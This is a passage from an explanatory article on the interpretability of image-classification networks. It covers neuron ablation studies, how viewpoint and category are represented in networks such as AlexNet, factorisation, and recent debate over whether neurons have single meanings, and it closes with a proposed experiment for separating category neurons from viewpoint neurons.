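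These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. In AlexNet too, removing a more selective neuron lowered overall accuracy less. But it lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class, since a selective neuron contributes a lot to a few classes while an unselective one may contribute a little to many. Zhou and colleagues also used a neuron's selectivities to predict which class its removal would affect most. They fitted the predictor on three trained networks, and it was right for 38% of neurons in two others, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

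Looking at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will suffer by chance whichever neuron the researchers remove. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing a random mixture of neurons instead of a single one. They rotated a layer's responses onto new axes, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the result back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed a single neuron, both in AlexNet and in the last block of ResNet-18, where Madan and colleagues scored neurons.

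Information doesn't have to be concentrated this way, though. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet, silencing half of the channels in its last convolutional layer at random in each training batch. This spread class information across the layer and lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Removing neurons one at a time can also understate their importance if several do the same job. Suppose ten category neurons each add 1 to the score for "Thunderbird", and the next-best label scores 5. Removing one neuron leaves a score of 9, so the network still names the car correctly. Removing six leaves a score of 4, so the network chooses the other label.

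Zhou and colleagues tested groups of neurons by repeatedly removing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. The comparison favours the chosen neurons, since the researchers picked them for the damage their removal caused, but it shows that accuracy on one class can depend on a small group.

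Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar disagreement between methods in another study from 2018. Removing neurons one at a time gave results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing them cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Ranadive and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively, in ResNet-50, and found that selective neurons were more important than random ones in the last group of layers. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons were important for most classes, others for specific classes, and some for none.

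Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing a neuron, as all these experiments do, can show that a trained network relies on it, but not that the network needed to learn such a neuron. The network might have learned another solution that worked equally well, so they controlled selectivity during training instead.

### Viewpoint in networks that learned only categories

A layer can contain viewpoint information even if none of its neurons is a viewpoint neuron. In *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs* (2015), Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues studied an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs without viewpoint labels. They gave it turntable photographs of 34 kinds of tabletop object. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the category from the layer's responses and a separate regression to predict the viewpoint. They tested both on pictures of new objects at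 a new camera height.

The classifier became more accurate from layer to layer and reached about 90% at the first fully connected layer. The regression was most accurate in the later convolutional layers, but its accuracy was still around 63% in the first two fully connected layers, so much of the viewpoint information survived almost to the output.

The researchers also tried to predict each picture's category and viewpoint from the pictures that produced the most similar responses. In those fully connected layers, using the nine most similar pictures worked as well for category as using only the most similar one, but predictions of viewpoint got worse as they included more pictures. This suggests that the responses to different views of one object are close together and separate from those of other categories, but are still arranged in order of angle. If the layers had discarded viewpoint,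 every view of an object would have produced the same response.

Bakry and colleagues then trained one copy of the network further on categories and another on viewpoints. Category training reduced the output layer's representation of each object's views almost to a line, and the regression's accuracy at predicting viewpoint from that layer fell to slightly below 50%. But in the layers just before the output, category training made viewpoint slightly easier to predict.

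The percentages may be too high. On the everyday photographs in Pascal3D+, one network scored 71.6% on the main viewpoint measure, although its answers were within 45 degrees of the truth only 61.3% of the time. The comparison between layers is more informative than the absolute values.

These results complicate one explanation of dilution. Madan and colleagues suggested that a Shared network has to preserve differences between viewpoints that the category half of a Separate network can discard, but Bakry and colleagues' network kept many of these differences even though it had no viewpoint task. Shared and Separate networks may therefore differ more in how their neurons represent viewpoint than in how much viewpoint information reaches the last convolutional layer.

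Two invented neurons show how viewpoint can survive among category neurons.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird, front | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Thunderbird, side | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Lancer, front | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lancer, side | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Both are excellent category neurons, with specialisation scores of 0.89. But the difference between their activations is positive for every front view and negative for every side view, so a regression on the pair could predict the viewpoint perfectly.

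The regression shows that a category network retains information about viewpoint, but not that the network uses it. The original pixels already contain the viewpoint, and the layers may have failed to remove it. The test also did not hold out particular combinations of category and viewpoint, so it does not show whether retaining this information helps or hurts on new combinations.

### Factorisation

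*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) distinguishes two ways for a visual system to keep viewpoint from interfering with identity. The system can discard viewpoint (invariance), or represent it in a part of the population's activity that doesn't affect identity (factorisation). Training on object identity alone does not determine which one a network will learn.

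Factorisation doesn't require specialised neurons. In the following example, both neurons mix car and viewpoint equally.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird, side | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Thunderbird, front | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Lancer, side | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lancer, front | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The two responses to each image are the coordinates of a point. Replacing the Lancer with the Thunderbird moves the point by (2, 2) from either viewpoint, and turning either car from front to side moves it by (2, −2). These directions are perpendicular, since 2 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 0. The sum of the two responses therefore identifies the car from either viewpoint, and the difference identifies the viewpoint for either car.

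Each of these neurons has a specialisation score of only 0.5, while a pure category neuron and a pure viewpoint neuron each score 1, even though both pairs separate category and viewpoint perfectly. Some of the dilution in Madan and colleagues' Shared networks could therefore be a harmless rotation of this kind.

The researchers could check their existing networks for factorisation, but finding perpendicular directions would not be enough to show it. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each combination of car (Lancer or Thunderbird) and view (front or side). The average change from Lancer to Thunderbird is then perpendicular to the average change from front to side, as it is in a factorised layer. But changing the car involves one pair of neurons in front views and a different pair in side views, so what the network learns about cars from the front doesn't carry over to the side. A useful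 test would check whether the same change of car moves the responses in the same direction from every angle, including angles held out for one of the cars.

### Mirror-image views

Some cells in a face-selective region of the macaque brain respond equally to the same face turned left or right, but differently to a frontal view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports the same viewpoint tuning in networks, where nobody designed it, and proposes a two-step explanation.

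The first step comes from training on symmetric objects. When a symmetric face turns to the left, the picture is roughly the mirror image of the face turned to the right, and both pictures have the same label. Training a network to tell such objects apart encourages it to represent a mirrored picture with a mirrored pattern of responses. The second step is pooling, which removes the difference between a pattern and its mirror image. One row of a channel might contain these invented responses:

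| Face | Responses from left to right | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Turned left | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Turned right | 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Frontal | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.10 |

After averaging, the neuron responds equally to the two turned faces and less to the frontal one. It is tuned to viewpoint, although training only required the network to distinguish categories.

This mechanism can't explain the viewpoint neurons in Madan and colleagues' car networks, because their images cover only the quarter turn from front to side, which contains no mirrored pairs. It could affect networks trained on a full turn, such as those of Sakai and colleagues. A neuron there might respond equally to a car facing left and a car facing right. Its invariance score would then indicate tolerance to half a turn, even if it didn't respond to the front or back of the car. The account also concerns views of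 faces, so it doesn't explain why a neuron would respond most strongly to the same angle for unrelated objects.

### Why a ReLU makes neurons special

Even if a layer's information can lie along any direction, the ReLU makes scoring individual neurons less arbitrary because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates of the same inputs are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, or 0 and 1.41. Applying the ReLU to these coordinates leaves both unchanged, so rotating them back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

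The next layer could undo the rotation if there were no ReLU, but with a ReLU the rotation usually changes the computation. The ReLU therefore distinguishes the axes that correspond to neurons from the random directions in Zhou and colleagues' control. This can lead training to align features with neurons, but a neuron may still have more than one meaning.

### The renewed case for neurons

Many researchers have thought that networks often store unrelated concepts in the same neurons because the concepts rarely occur together, an idea known as superposition. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also suggested that measurements of single neurons miss some of what a network detects. In that paper, sparse autoencoders split some of the network's mixed neurons into more specific features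 and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, that the field had misread the neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, because it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

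Most of the new evidence comes from language models. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, which treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Part of the increase comes from better tools, so it doesn't measure how much the neurons' meanings changed.

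Other work on language models supports using neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation in terms of neurons took no more parts than describing it in terms of sparse autoencoder features. They also used neurons to trace how a model computes its outputs.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose. Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because its effect may depend on which other neurons are active.

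A neuron that mainly detects the front of a Thunderbird would count as having a single meaning, but it is a combination neuron because it responds to both category and viewpoint. High estimates of single-meaning neurons therefore don't imply high specialisation scores, even in a vision network.

In the essay, Cammarata reports more than a hundred "pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. InceptionV1 learned to classify objects without viewpoint labels, so if these are viewpoint neurons, such neurons can form even when the loss has no viewpoint term. However, a neuron that detects a V shape may respond to a contour in the image rather than to the object's angle. The cat-and-car neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table. Scoring the neurons on a grid of cars and dogs shown from known angles would help to distinguish viewpoint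 neurons from contour detectors.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they name cells. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can mislead, because researchers choose the test images and may miss what the cell responds to most strongly. A grid of five cars has the same limitation, since a neuron that responds only to the Thunderbird on that grid might be detecting a headlight shape that many other cars have.

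Viewpoint may also be easier to understand as a pattern across neurons because it varies continuously. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes smooth structures in the responses of several kinds of model, including circular loops for days of the week in language models and curved surfaces for colours in image models. A network's responses to an object as it makes a full turn could also form a loop. For instance, four neurons might respond most strongly to the front, right, back and left of every object. Halfway between front and right, the front and right neurons would both respond at about 0.7 of their maximum, and identifying the exact angle would require both. Each would still be a viewpoint neuron, so a layer can have both specialised neurons and a loop.

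### The missing experiment

If a Shared network uses its category neurons to name objects and its viewpoint neurons to judge viewpoint, removing the category neurons should make it worse at naming objects but leave its viewpoint answers largely unchanged. Removing the viewpoint neurons should do the reverse. No published study appears to have tested this. The closest experiments in vision switched off whole branches of small networks trained on the angle and colour of stripes. They show that separate branches can serve separate tasks, but not that separate neurons in a shared layer do.

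It would be especially useful to apply Zhou and colleagues' method of measuring each class separately to every cell of the grid, because removing different kinds of neuron should produce different patterns of damage across the classes.

| Neurons removed | Effect on naming the car | Effect on naming the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Category neurons for the Thunderbird | Worse for the Thunderbird from every angle | Little change |
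| Viewpoint neurons for the side | Little change | Worse for side views of every car |
| Neurons for the Thunderbird from the side | Worse for that combination | Worse for that combination |
| Mixed neurons in a factorised layer | Worse for several combinations | Worse for several combinations |

The last row follows from the factorised example above. Without Neuron 1, the layer can't distinguish the Thunderbird from the side and the Lancer from the front by car or by viewpoint, because Neuron 2 gives a response of 2 to both. Removing the direction that is the sum of the two neurons would erase the information about the car but leave the viewpoint readable from their difference. If removing directions separated the two tasks much more cleanly than removing neurons did, directions would be the better thing to measure.

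Researchers would need to remove neurons in groups, since several may do the same job, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. The random neurons should also have similar total weights, because Zhou and colleagues found that removing neurons with larger weights did more damage. It would be worth trying both setting the neurons' responses to zero and fixing them at their average, since Morcos and colleagues found that the second did more harm.

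Researchers should choose the neurons using only responses to combinations that occur in training, as with the specialisation score. They could then compare two groups of category neurons that are equally selective but differ in invariance. If removing the more invariant group lowered accuracy more on held-out combinations, but no more on familiar ones, this would be direct evidence that the network relies on invariance to generalise.
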